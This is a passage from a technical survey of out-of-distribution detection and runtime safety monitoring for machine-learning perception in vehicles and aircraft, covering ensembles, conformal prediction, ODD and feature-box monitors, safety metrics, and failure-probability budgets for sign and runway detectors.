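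Ulmer and Cinà's proof requires every weight in the final region of each network to be nonzero. In a two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated this condition. The theorem does not specify the value at which the uncertainty settles. If an ensemble's members split three to two, a threshold of 0.9 would still reject the label, so an ensemble can detect distant inputs if its members disagree enough. Ulmer and Cinà found fewer areas of constant uncertainty with a training method that encourages members to differ, but they say detection often remains unreliable in practice.

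The result applies most directly to tables of numbers, where one value can be far too large. Hospitals report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in one of two units that differ by a factor of about 88. If a record from one hospital enters another's model unconverted, a normal value of 1 can appear as 88. The models in an ensemble might all give the same wrong risk estimate with high confidence, whereas a simple range check would reject the value.

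For the sign recogniser, a shared gap in the training data is probably the greater danger. If all five networks were trained only on summer photographs of Munich, they may misread a frosted sign in the same way. Their agreement is therefore evidence of a correct reading only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes.

### Distance from the training data

Some classifiers do become uncertain far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, which build each score from bell-shaped curves around the training examples, much like the anchors in the learned ODD. Far from every example, all the curves are close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the K labels gets a confidence of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of achieving the same guarantee with a class of neural networks.

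Distance between raw images is a poor guide to whether they show similar things, so many methods measure distance between a network's internal features instead. One common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

e(x) is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average list for label c, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 10 units adds 1 to the squared distance for a feature that usually varies by 10 units, and 100 for a feature that usually varies by 1 unit.

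The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual features. In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped. Similarly, a recogniser trained only to tell German signs apart may give an advertisement with a large "30" almost the same features as a 30 sign.

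Li and colleagues examined four networks trained on ImageNet, using three sets of unfamiliar images. For each network and image set, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a detector in service would not have the unfamiliar examples. Even this classifier could not separate the harder sets cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That seems slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

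Selecting the most useful features for a particular set of unfamiliar inputs raised the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the features that worked best for new kinds of object made the method worse at detecting textures and the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist. A developer can therefore tune the distance for one expected kind of input, but this may make it worse at detecting another.

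### Conformal prediction and its missing guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one label and a confidence. It mathematically guarantees that the set contains the right label at least, say, 95% of the time, even if the network is badly calibrated.

In a basic version, the developers take 999 labelled signs that were not used in training. For each, they calculate one minus the confidence that the network gave to the correct label, then take the 950th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.8, the set of possible labels for a new sign contains every label with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the network gives a distant sign a confidence of 0.5 for 30 and 0.45 for 80, the set is {30, 80}, and the car can obey the lower limit.

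The guarantee requires the new sign and the 999 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for signs drawn independently from one distribution, but not for frosted signs in the recogniser's first winter if the earlier signs all date from summer. If the correct label gets a confidence below 0.2 on 15% of the frosted signs, the sets contain the correct label for only 85% of them, and nobody can detect the shortfall from the calculation alone.

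The size of a set can also mislead. If the network misreads a rare sign as a 30 with a confidence of 0.98, the set contains only "30", just as it would for a clean 30 sign in June. If the correct label is missing from the closed list, no set can contain it. Even without a shift, the 95% is an average, so the sets can miss the correct label far more than 5% of the time on a weak slice such as small signs at dusk.

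Developers can correct for a covariate shift by weighting the earlier signs, if they know how much more often each kind of sign appears under the new conditions. This might work when the share of wet roads rises from 5% to 20%, but it cannot work for frost if none of the 999 signs was frosted, because there are no frosted signs to weight.

### No representative sample of everything else

All these methods work on some unfamiliar inputs and fail on others. A safety engineer would like one figure for how often a detector misses inputs outside the training distribution. Testers can calculate an error rate for familiar inputs from a random sample, but outside T there is no agreed distribution to sample from. Inputs there include frosted signs, advertisements, Chinese characters and camera noise, and nobody can say in what proportions.

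The detector's overall miss rate depends on the mix of unfamiliar images in the test set, so a rate measured on one mix may not hold for another. With Hein and colleagues' noise training, the detector accepted 11.8% of house numbers and 71.1% of CIFAR-100 photographs as familiar. It would therefore miss about 18% of unfamiliar images in a test set with nine house numbers for every CIFAR-100 photograph, and about 65% if the proportions were reversed.

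Tambon and colleagues reviewed research published between 2015 and 2020 and found that the measured performance of a detector of unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on which samples the researchers choose, and that no theory guarantees how many others it will miss. These misses matter most for certification because the system treats an unsafe input as safe. Kläs and colleagues assume that a system is certain to fail on inputs outside its intended scope, because there are infinitely many of them and nobody can test them representatively.

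The difficulty applies to learning as well as testing. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, ask when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. In operation, the inputs come from a mixture

D = (1 − π) × D_in + π × D_out

where D_in is the familiar distribution, D_out is an unknown unfamiliar one and π is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable for a class of mixtures if some algorithm A satisfies

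E[R(A(S)) − R*] ≤ ε(n)

for every mixture in the class. S is a set of n familiar examples, A(S) is the classifier and detector that the algorithm produces from them, R is the expected loss on the mixture, and R* is the lowest loss that any available classifier could achieve. The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the class contains every possible mixture, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, suppose the German photographs include some faded 30 signs. On one route, unfamiliar signs never look like faded German ones, so the detector should accept images that look like faded 30 signs. On another route, nine out of ten such images show foreign signs, so it should reject them. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the detector is too, and it must do badly on one of the routes however many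 German photographs are collected.

Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues show that detectors based on fully connected networks can learn it in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible small sign images has more than 16,000 digits, so a guarantee that holds as the data grow without limit may be of no use with 100,000 photographs.

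They find that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect a single one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that one bound hold across the whole class (uniform learnability). They let the amount of data needed vary from case to case (non-uniform learnability), and several of the negative results become positive. They also provide algorithms and calculate how many examples these need. When preparing a safety case under this weaker guarantee, a supplier who does not know which case applies may not know when the data are sufficient.

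### Testing a restricted class of shifts

The best reply to the impossibility argument is to make a narrower claim. A supplier cannot show that a detector rejects everything unfamiliar, but can test whether it rejects signs seen through a fogged windscreen. The estimator's own ODD helps here by replacing "everything else" with a list of conditions and limits. Dario and colleagues ran a restricted test of this kind with noisy runway images.

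If the detector rejects all of 299 randomly chosen images taken through fogged windscreens, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that condition is below 1%. A supplier testing 20 conditions has to allow for the chance that at least one result is misleading, and can do so by requiring 99.75% confidence for each condition. That takes 597 images per condition without a miss, or about 12,000 in total, which is practical for most suppliers.

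The images must represent each condition as it occurs on the road. Tests on clear photographs with fog added by software support claims only about simulated fog. The supplier should also keep some conditions out of development and use them only for the final test. Hein and colleagues similarly did not train on the unfamiliar image collections used in their evaluation or tune the method to each one. Without this precaution, a detector may do well only because its designers fitted it to the test.

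A detector that succeeds on the listed conditions may still fail on others. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, anyone who judged the detector by its good results on noise and house numbers would have overestimated its performance on CIFAR-100. A detector can also fail on a combination of conditions that it handles separately, and new objects such as electric scooters appear after the list is complete.

The restricted claim is still worth making, because many foreseeable shifts are specific enough to test. A supplier usually knows which camera will replace the current one and which countries border Germany. For inputs beyond the list, the safest choice is still to assume certain failure, as Kläs and colleagues do, but the safety case then depends on how often those inputs occur. They note that test statistics alone are usually not enough to estimate this frequency, so developers also need records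 from cars in service and deliberately pessimistic estimates from experts.

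## Telling the zones apart during operation

After a supplier has shown that a detector rejects signs seen through fogged windscreens, the detector still has to run in a moving car, where nobody labels the images. The car can use only its own sensors and the network to decide whether to act on a predicted label.

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors into three kinds, one for each of the boundaries O, T and F. For each kind, the table adds a sign that the monitor would wrongly accept.

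| Monitor | Signal | Boundary | Sign it would wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | position, time, weather, speed, sensor health | O | rare German sign, misread in daylight |
| Distribution monitor | properties of the image | T | Austrian 30 sign just across the border |
| Model-scope monitor | the network's internal features or outputs | F | sign misread with normal features and high confidence |

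Dario and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution detector" only for monitors that examine the input alone, although most researchers would also apply it to monitors that examine a network's internal features. They exclude the second kind because unusual features can come either from an unfamiliar image or from the network processing a familiar one incorrectly. Under their scheme, confidence thresholds, ensembles and the Mahalanobis distance between features count as model-scope monitoring. Developers should therefore judge these methods by the errors they catch, as Guérin argues.

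### Written limits for the ODD

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits. For Dario and colleagues' runway detector, the limits apply to the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite positioning and inertial sensors would measure in service. The monitor rejects the image if any value is out of range. Engineers can read and verify such rules, so this is the easiest kind of monitor to certify.

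Torens, Jünger and colleagues built an ODD monitor for an air taxi that uses a camera to look for people on its landing pad (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). The aircraft may fly as high as 100 metres and as fast as 15 m/s, but the network's ODD covers only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. From higher up, a person covers fewer pixels, and speed can blur the image.

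To check a height limit, the monitor has to subtract the terrain height, which it takes from a map, because satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth. Another rule keeps the aircraft inside a virtual fence around part of the airfield, where the background is uniform. The monitor can then check the aircraft's position instead of checking the image for grass, cars and houses, which is much harder.

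A monitor can also learn the boundary. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes learned monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. The paper defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system, which is closer to F than to the written O. These monitors give useful early warning, but engineers cannot verify a learned boundary by reading it.

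### Quantile limits on four image properties

An image contains too many numbers for a simple estimate of its distribution. After interviewing perception experts, Torens and colleagues chose four properties, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze can lower it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread and stands in for contrast.
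- The edge value is the share of pixels that differ clearly from their neighbours. Blur lowers it.

If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

where the sum runs over the 256 grey values. The maximum is 8, so the monitor divides H by 8. For the edge value, it applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with those around it, and counts the pixels where the result is at least 25.

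Dario and colleagues use the same four properties. They calculate them for every training image, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) to each property, and set limits at extreme quantiles, such as 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. If the limits cut off 1% at each end, each property excludes about 2% of images that resemble the training set, so the monitor should reject at most about 8% of them.

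Separate limits on each property can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a fairly dark image with many edges. Torens and colleagues therefore also calculate a Mahalanobis distance across all four properties. Neither method identifies what the image shows. A Chinese sign can have the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edge value as a German one, and Dario and colleagues accept that detecting new content requires more complex methods.

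### Boxes around internal features

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced a simple model-scope monitor in *Outside the Box* (2019). Developers build and use it as follows:

1. Run the network on the training images and record its features at one layer.
2. Sort the lists of features into clusters of similar ones.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ of every feature i. These limits define a box.
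4. In operation, accept a prediction only if its features v satisfy lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i in at least one box.

Suppose a network has two features, and signs correctly read as "30" give values near (1, 1) by day and (9, 9) at dusk. A single box around both groups would also accept (1, 9), which no training sign produced, but two boxes would reject it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes this weakness of single boxes and gives clustering as the remedy. The check is fast because it only compares each feature with two limits per box. Developers can also enlarge the boxes, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

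Dario and colleagues take the features from the last layer before the detector's output, with one list for each runway the detector finds. They build the boxes only from correct detections, following a refinement by Guérin and colleagues. A monitor of this kind can't catch a runway the detector misses, because without a detection it has no features to check.

Other model-scope monitors look for inconsistent outputs. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes monitoring that compares detected objects with the labels found in the same part of the training images, and checks whether an object stays consistent as a tracker follows it. In the sign recogniser, such a monitor might flag a sign read as 30 in one frame and 80 in the next.

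### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics that apply to any kind of monitor. Dario and colleagues simplify them to counts of single images. For n images:

- Safety gain = (wrong predictions that the monitor rejects) / n
- Residual hazard = (wrong predictions that the monitor accepts) / n
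- Availability cost = (correct predictions that the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. A monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard, so developers also need to measure the availability cost.

In a complete system, testers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes such a test for drone emergency landings. The researchers gave every possible landing zone a safety score and compared the zones the drone chose with and without each monitor.

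### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on the 2,212 unaltered synthetic images, each showing one runway. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
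| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD + distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD + model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Distribution + model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors roughly halve the hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they also reject correct predictions on 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

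Much of the reduction in hazard comes from the number of images the three monitors reject, which is 40.8% of the total. Rejecting the same number at random would have lowered the hazard to about 0.120. Of the predictions the monitors accept, 17.7% are wrong, compared with 20.2% without the monitors. Only the model-scope monitor, used alone, picks out errors much better than chance.

About half of the availability cost comes from enforcing the ODD. The ODD monitor uses the exact position recorded with each synthetic image, so every image it rejects is outside the permitted approach. It rejects 20.5% of all images. The detector was right on about 78% of those, although it was not required to work there. These correct predictions account for 0.159 of the 0.311 availability cost, and the other two monitors account for the rest.

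Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Separately, the monitors catch 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors, and together they catch 48%. Three independent monitors with the same separate rates would together catch about 51%, so these monitors overlap about as much as independent ones would.

The second experiment used the foggy, blurred, bright and noisy versions of these images. The ODD monitor cannot detect these alterations. The table gives the results for the strongest level of each alteration, as shares of all images.

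| Alteration | Errors | Errors caught by distribution monitor | Errors caught by model-scope monitor | Correct predictions rejected by distribution monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.047 | 0.184 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.130 | 0.384 |
| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.204 | 0.395 |
| Frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.083 | 0.433 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.080 | 0.666 |

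Under the strongest camera noise, the distribution monitor catches every error because it rejects every image. This is sensible when the detector is wrong on 82% of images. Rejecting almost 95% of images in thick fog is harder to defend, since the detector is right on about 71% of images there.

The model-scope monitor performs worse than chance under the strongest noise, rejecting 46% of correct predictions but only 6% of wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network, so whatever disturbs the network disturbs them too. Another likely reason is that the detector finds no runway in many noisy images, leaving the monitor no detection to check.

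With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubles to 38.6%, but the distribution monitor rejects only 19.4% of the images, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejects without any alteration. This kind of blur presumably leaves the four properties close to their usual values. Even with the model-scope monitor added, 27.5% of the images result in errors that neither monitor catches.

### Why the order matters

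Dario and colleagues run the ODD monitor first, then the distribution monitor, then the detector and finally the model-scope monitor. This order saves time because the detector does not have to process images that an earlier monitor has rejected. With fixed limits, the order does not change the totals, because the system discards a prediction if any monitor rejects it.

The order of the monitors also determines which cause the system assigns to an alarm. An ODD exit may require a handover, a noisy camera may require a switch to another sensor, and a single doubtful detection may only require waiting for the next frame. If the model-scope monitor ran first and rejected a noisy image, the system could mistake a camera fault for an isolated misreading. Dario and colleagues add that the model-scope monitor is unreliable on heavily altered images, so it should assess only the images that remain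 after the earlier checks.

A monitor's apparent value also depends on the order in which the monitors run. The ODD monitor adds 0.046 to the safety gain if it runs first but only 0.026 if last. A designer who wants to drop one monitor should therefore compare how much each adds when the other two are already running. Removing either the distribution monitor or the model-scope monitor would reduce the safety gain by 0.023, but removing the distribution monitor would reduce availability cost by 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the model-scope monitor.

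### Limits of the runway study

All the images are synthetic, and the small detector makes errors on a fifth of them. A better detector would make different errors, and the same monitors might catch a larger or smaller share of those. The published figures also do not match exactly. A recall of 0.781 means the detector failed to locate the runway correctly in 21.9% of the images, but the stated error rate is 20.2%.

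Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, so their study cannot distinguish scattered losses from consecutive ones. Losing 40% of images at random might hardly affect a landing, because the next image arrives a moment later, but losing every image for ten seconds could force the aircraft to abandon its approach. They also assume perfect position data and test only one setting of each monitor, so another setting might give a better balance between hazard and availability.

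The distribution monitor rejected 19.1% of the unaltered images. If the limits were set at the 1% given as an example, this is more than twice the rate expected from the training images. The test runways probably look different from the 22 used to fit the monitor. Limits based on a small set of places may therefore cause many false alarms elsewhere.

### Flight tests over mannequins

Torens and colleagues tested their monitoring on a six-rotor drone at Cochstedt airport in Germany in October 2022. They used mannequins so that the drone did not have to fly over people. The onboard camera recorded 6,993 images during 12 flights. In six of the flights, they deliberately broke at least one ODD limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

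The 587 randomly chosen images that were labelled contained 684 mannequins. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images inside the ODD, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

This difference is much larger than in the runway study, where the detector made errors on 22% of the images outside the permitted approach and 20% of those inside it. A mannequin looks very small from 80 metres, whereas a runway looks almost the same from just outside the approach limits as from just inside them. An ODD monitor reduces errors only if the written limits lie near the point where the network begins to fail.

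The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers chose the flights. With fewer flights outside the ODD, the overall result would have been closer to 87%. The network also missed 13% of mannequins inside the ODD, and no ODD monitor could have prevented that. The monitoring was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested its effect on the data but not on a landing.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same. The edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so any limit between those values would have separated the two sets perfectly. But this was one kind of blur on one flight, and the researchers compared the values afterwards instead of testing a preset limit. In the runway study, a monitor that used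 the same four properties failed to detect the frosted blur.

### Checking what the network has recognised

The box monitor checks whether features are unusual, but not what they represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes checking whether the network has recognised parts of a runway. The paper's network locates the runway's four corners and represents each small patch of the image as a list of 384 numbers. An algorithm approximates each list as a combination of at most 8 patterns from a dictionary of 512.

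The researchers then separate patterns that reflect content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, from those that reflect style, such as haze or colour. They use images from two simulators and two satellite services. A pattern counts as content if it appears about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it is concentrated in one or two. The cut-off is the median, so half the patterns always count as content. On average, about 82% of the network's reliance was on content patterns.

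The monitor records which patterns are present in an image and calculates the probability that the image is in scope:

P = σ(b + Σ βⱼ × aⱼ)

aⱼ is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 if it is absent, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Because the constant b cannot be positive and the weights βⱼ cannot be negative, an image with none of the relevant patterns gets a probability of at most 0.5, and each pattern found can only raise it. The fitted monitor used only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those were content patterns. A reviewer can look at the patches behind each pattern, but can hardly inspect the limits of a feature box in the same way.

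The monitor achieved an AUC of 0.96 on an easy test, which compared image sections that contained the runway with sections in which all four corners were out of view. This shows that the monitor can usually detect whether a runway is present, but not that it can detect whether the network has located the runway accurately. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, and the network's average error on test images was 4.4 pixels. A more useful test would check whether the monitor rejects those inaccurate predictions.

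The separation of content from style is also uncertain, because a pattern that depends on clear skies would count as content if all four sources show clear skies. A version of the network trained from scratch relied on content patterns almost as much (80%), but its average error was 7.4 pixels, so heavy reliance on content does not guarantee accuracy. The proposal is a promising way to explain a rejection to a reviewer, but the evidence does not yet show that it catches dangerous errors.

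### Choosing a threshold without the threat

An AUC summarises a monitor's performance over all thresholds, but a monitor in service runs at only one. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways to choose that threshold. They combined the three image collections from Guérin and colleagues' study with two network designs and four monitoring methods to get 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats, including new kinds of object, blurred images and adversarial attacks.

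For every monitor and threat, they selected thresholds using four sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

Including only the relevant threat worked best, as one would expect. Adding the other eight did not reliably help. Scores for such a varied collection spread widely, which can push the threshold too far in either direction. For unknown threats, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone and choosing the threshold that maximises

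g = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of errors that the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts. The common alternative, F1, combines recall with precision, but thresholds chosen by F1 rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases. If the model is wrong on 90% of the tuning images, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of about 0.95, but the specificity is zero and so g is also zero.

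Many researchers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. Dang and colleagues found that this rule keeps more correct predictions but misses more errors than maximising g. Their statistical tests compare rankings, so they do not show how large the differences would be on a road. The study also means that a published result may be too optimistic if the researchers tuned the threshold on the same kind of threat they tested it on.

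Later work also tends to tune thresholds on normal operation, but lets them vary. *ReAP* (2026), a robot monitor, sets its thresholds from successful runs only and can use different values for different stages of a task. It raises an alarm if either its current failure score or its predicted future score is too high. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep adapting in service, which can change the scale of their uncertainty values, so a threshold fixed before release is no longer sufficient.

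*ReAP* also compares limits for each moment with a band for the entire run. False alarms accumulate when each moment has its own limits. If each of 100 moments has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs will have at least one.

### Who decides, and what a false alarm costs

Standards leave much of this decision to the developer. Torens and colleagues report that ASTM F3269-21, a standard practice for runtime assurance of aircraft, gives only general guidance on where to set the thresholds and does not specify when to switch to the backup function. They set their own ODD limits using the available training data and engineering judgement.

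The choice depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. If accepting a wrong prediction costs M and rejecting a correct one costs R, the system should reject a prediction when its probability of being wrong is greater than

R / (R + M)

If a missed error is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A machine-learning engineer can calculate the probability, but estimating the relative harm requires a safety assessment of the whole vehicle. The rule also works only if the network's probability is trustworthy, which it may not be outside U.

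If the air taxi's network misses a person, the aircraft could land on them. If it detects a person who isn't there, the aircraft can hover, try another pad or ask a pilot for help. Torens and colleagues warn that such false detections can still become dangerous when these options run out. Repeated rejections by a monitor would carry the same risk, since hovering drains the battery. In their design, a warning light alerts the pilot when the monitor rejects an image, and counters show how many images it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image and can decide whether to abort.

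In a car, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that checks 30 camera images a second produces 1,080 false alarms an hour. *TERMon* (2026) limits the false-alarm rate for single predictions and then combines the results over time to detect persistent problems. A sign recogniser could similarly wait until the monitor has rejected 6 of the last 10 images. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 6 metres in the 0.2 seconds it takes to collect 6 images. Waiting filters out isolated false alarms but not persistent ones, such as those caused by low sun shining into the camera for a minute.

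*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the three metrics to a road scenario and treats unnecessary interventions as lost availability. On a busy road, this can understate the harm, because a car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Developers should count such collisions as hazard, which they can measure by simulating the same drives with and without the monitor.

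## Combining the zones in one failure probability

With all three monitors running, the runway detector had a residual hazard of 0.105, but this figure came from a test set in which about a fifth of the images were outside the ODD. In service, the aircraft would probably spend a different share of its time outside the ODD, which would change the hazard. To judge whether a system is safe enough, developers therefore have to weight the failure rate in each zone by how often the system operates there.

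### Two failure rates, weighted by use

Kläs and colleagues start with two zones, inside and outside the ODD. Let q be the probability that a use of the component takes place outside the ODD, and let f_in and f_out be the failure rates inside and outside. The total failure probability is then

p = f_in × (1 − q) + f_out × q

Their example is a component that decides whether an image contains a stop sign. It fails if it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. Images without stop signs don't count, so p is a rate per stop sign, and false alarms would need a separate target.

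Developers can estimate f_in by testing and q from records of where cars drive. Since nobody can sample everything outside the ODD representatively, Kläs and colleagues set f_out to 1:

p ≤ f_in × (1 − q) + q

A supplier might want to use 10% instead of 100%, perhaps because French stop signs look much like German ones. To do so, the supplier has to name the conditions to which the 10% applies and test the component in them. The supplier could then add those conditions to the ODD.

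### The stop-sign target

Kläs and colleagues assume that a safety analysis of the vehicle has set a target of p ≤ 0.002, which the supplier must demonstrate with 99.99% confidence. The ODD is public streets in Germany.

If the car never leaves the ODD, q is zero and f_in can be as high as 0.002. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the component must then miss fewer than 149. The limit is well below 200 to allow for chance.

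In practice, drivers cross into France. From fleet data and the rate at which signs have changed in the past, the supplier might estimate q at 0.0005. The permitted rate inside the ODD becomes

f_in ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

which allows about 105 misses in the same test. One use in 2,000 outside the ODD thus takes up a quarter of the permitted failures.

The supplier can recover some of this if the car detects a share d of its use outside the ODD and handles it safely. Only the undetected part then counts:

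p ≤ f_in × (1 − q) + q × (1 − d)

Suppose half of the outside use takes place abroad and satellite positioning detects 99% of that half. Then d is 0.495, the undetected part is about 0.00025, and the permitted rate inside rises to about 0.00175. Kläs and colleagues do not count learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can validate their detection rates in absolute terms.

The paper's figure at this step is 0.0025, because it also counts warnings about failures inside the ODD. In its example, the component flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. With so few failures, the data support only a detection rate of at least about 30% at 99.99% confidence. The 0.0025 figure also relies on two statistical bounds, each with a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so strictly it holds with 99.98% confidence.

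### When no test result is good enough

Every undetected use outside the ODD counts as a failure, so the rate of such uses reduces the permitted failure rate inside the ODD almost one for one. The table shows the effect for the target of 0.002. All the limits on misses except the first are approximate.

| Undetected use outside the ODD | Permitted failure rate inside | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
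|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 148 |
| 0.00025 | 0.00175 | 125 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 105 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 63 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 | target out of reach |

At 0.002, even a component that never fails inside the ODD only just meets the target, and no finite test can prove that it never fails. With 100,000 images, the limit is slightly lower, about 0.0019, because a test with no misses cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 0.00009.

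Kläs and colleagues treat q as a function of time because signs and streets change after release. If q grew from zero by 0.0005 a year, undetected use outside the ODD would reach 0.002 after four years with no detection, or after nearly eight years with d at 0.495. More testing on the original ODD could not extend either period. The supplier would have to detect more of the use outside the ODD, or update the ODD and test the component under the new conditions.

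### Adding the coverage gap

Kläs and colleagues count encountering a redesigned German stop sign as use outside the component's scope. But the sign stands on a public street in Germany, so it is inside the written ODD and belongs in the coverage gap. Their formula has no separate term for the gap. The extension below is not in their paper, and its numbers are invented.

Let g be the share of use that falls in the coverage gap, f_g the failure rate there, and f_c the failure rate in the covered region, where O and T overlap. Then

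p ≤ f_c × (1 − q − g) + f_g × g + q × (1 − d)

Suppose the component misses 0.05% of stop signs in the covered region and 10% in the gap. The gap makes up 2% of use, q is 0.0005, and the car detects none of its use outside the ODD.

| Zone | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered region | 0.9795 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Coverage gap | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |
| Outside the ODD | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
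| Total | 1 | | 0.0030 |

The total is 50% above the target, and two-thirds of the total comes from the gap. But if the supplier collected the test images the same way as the training images, the test would contain almost no images from the gap. The component would then miss about 50 of 100,000 signs and pass easily.

Improving the component on familiar signs would not solve this, since the total would still be 0.0025 even if it never missed one. Halving the failure rate in the gap would bring the total just below 0.002, and so would collecting enough data to halve the gap itself.

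Some of the gap can be sampled, unlike the region outside the ODD. If the supplier knows that frosted signs are missing from the data, it can test the system on 180 randomly chosen images of them. If the system misses none, the supplier can be 99.99% confident that the failure rate on frosted signs is below 5%. For a part of the gap that nobody has thought of, the only defensible rate is again 1. If f_g were 1 throughout the gap, the gap could make up no more than about 0.1% of use.

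In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show with real data how a pooled rate can hide such a problem. They divided an ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimated a separate success rate for each. Their object detector, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, found 65.3% of the people in the test images, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Finding all 22 would have raised the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

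Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate in fog at 25%, slightly above 5 out of 22, because their method pulls estimates from small samples towards a starting value of 50%. They class fog among the situations where performance "appears adequate" but more testing is necessary. This is hard to accept because, if the 22 results were independent, a true rate of 65% would be very unlikely to produce only 5 detections. However, the results may not be independent, since several of the people may have appeared in the same few images.

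### Whether the test data match the use

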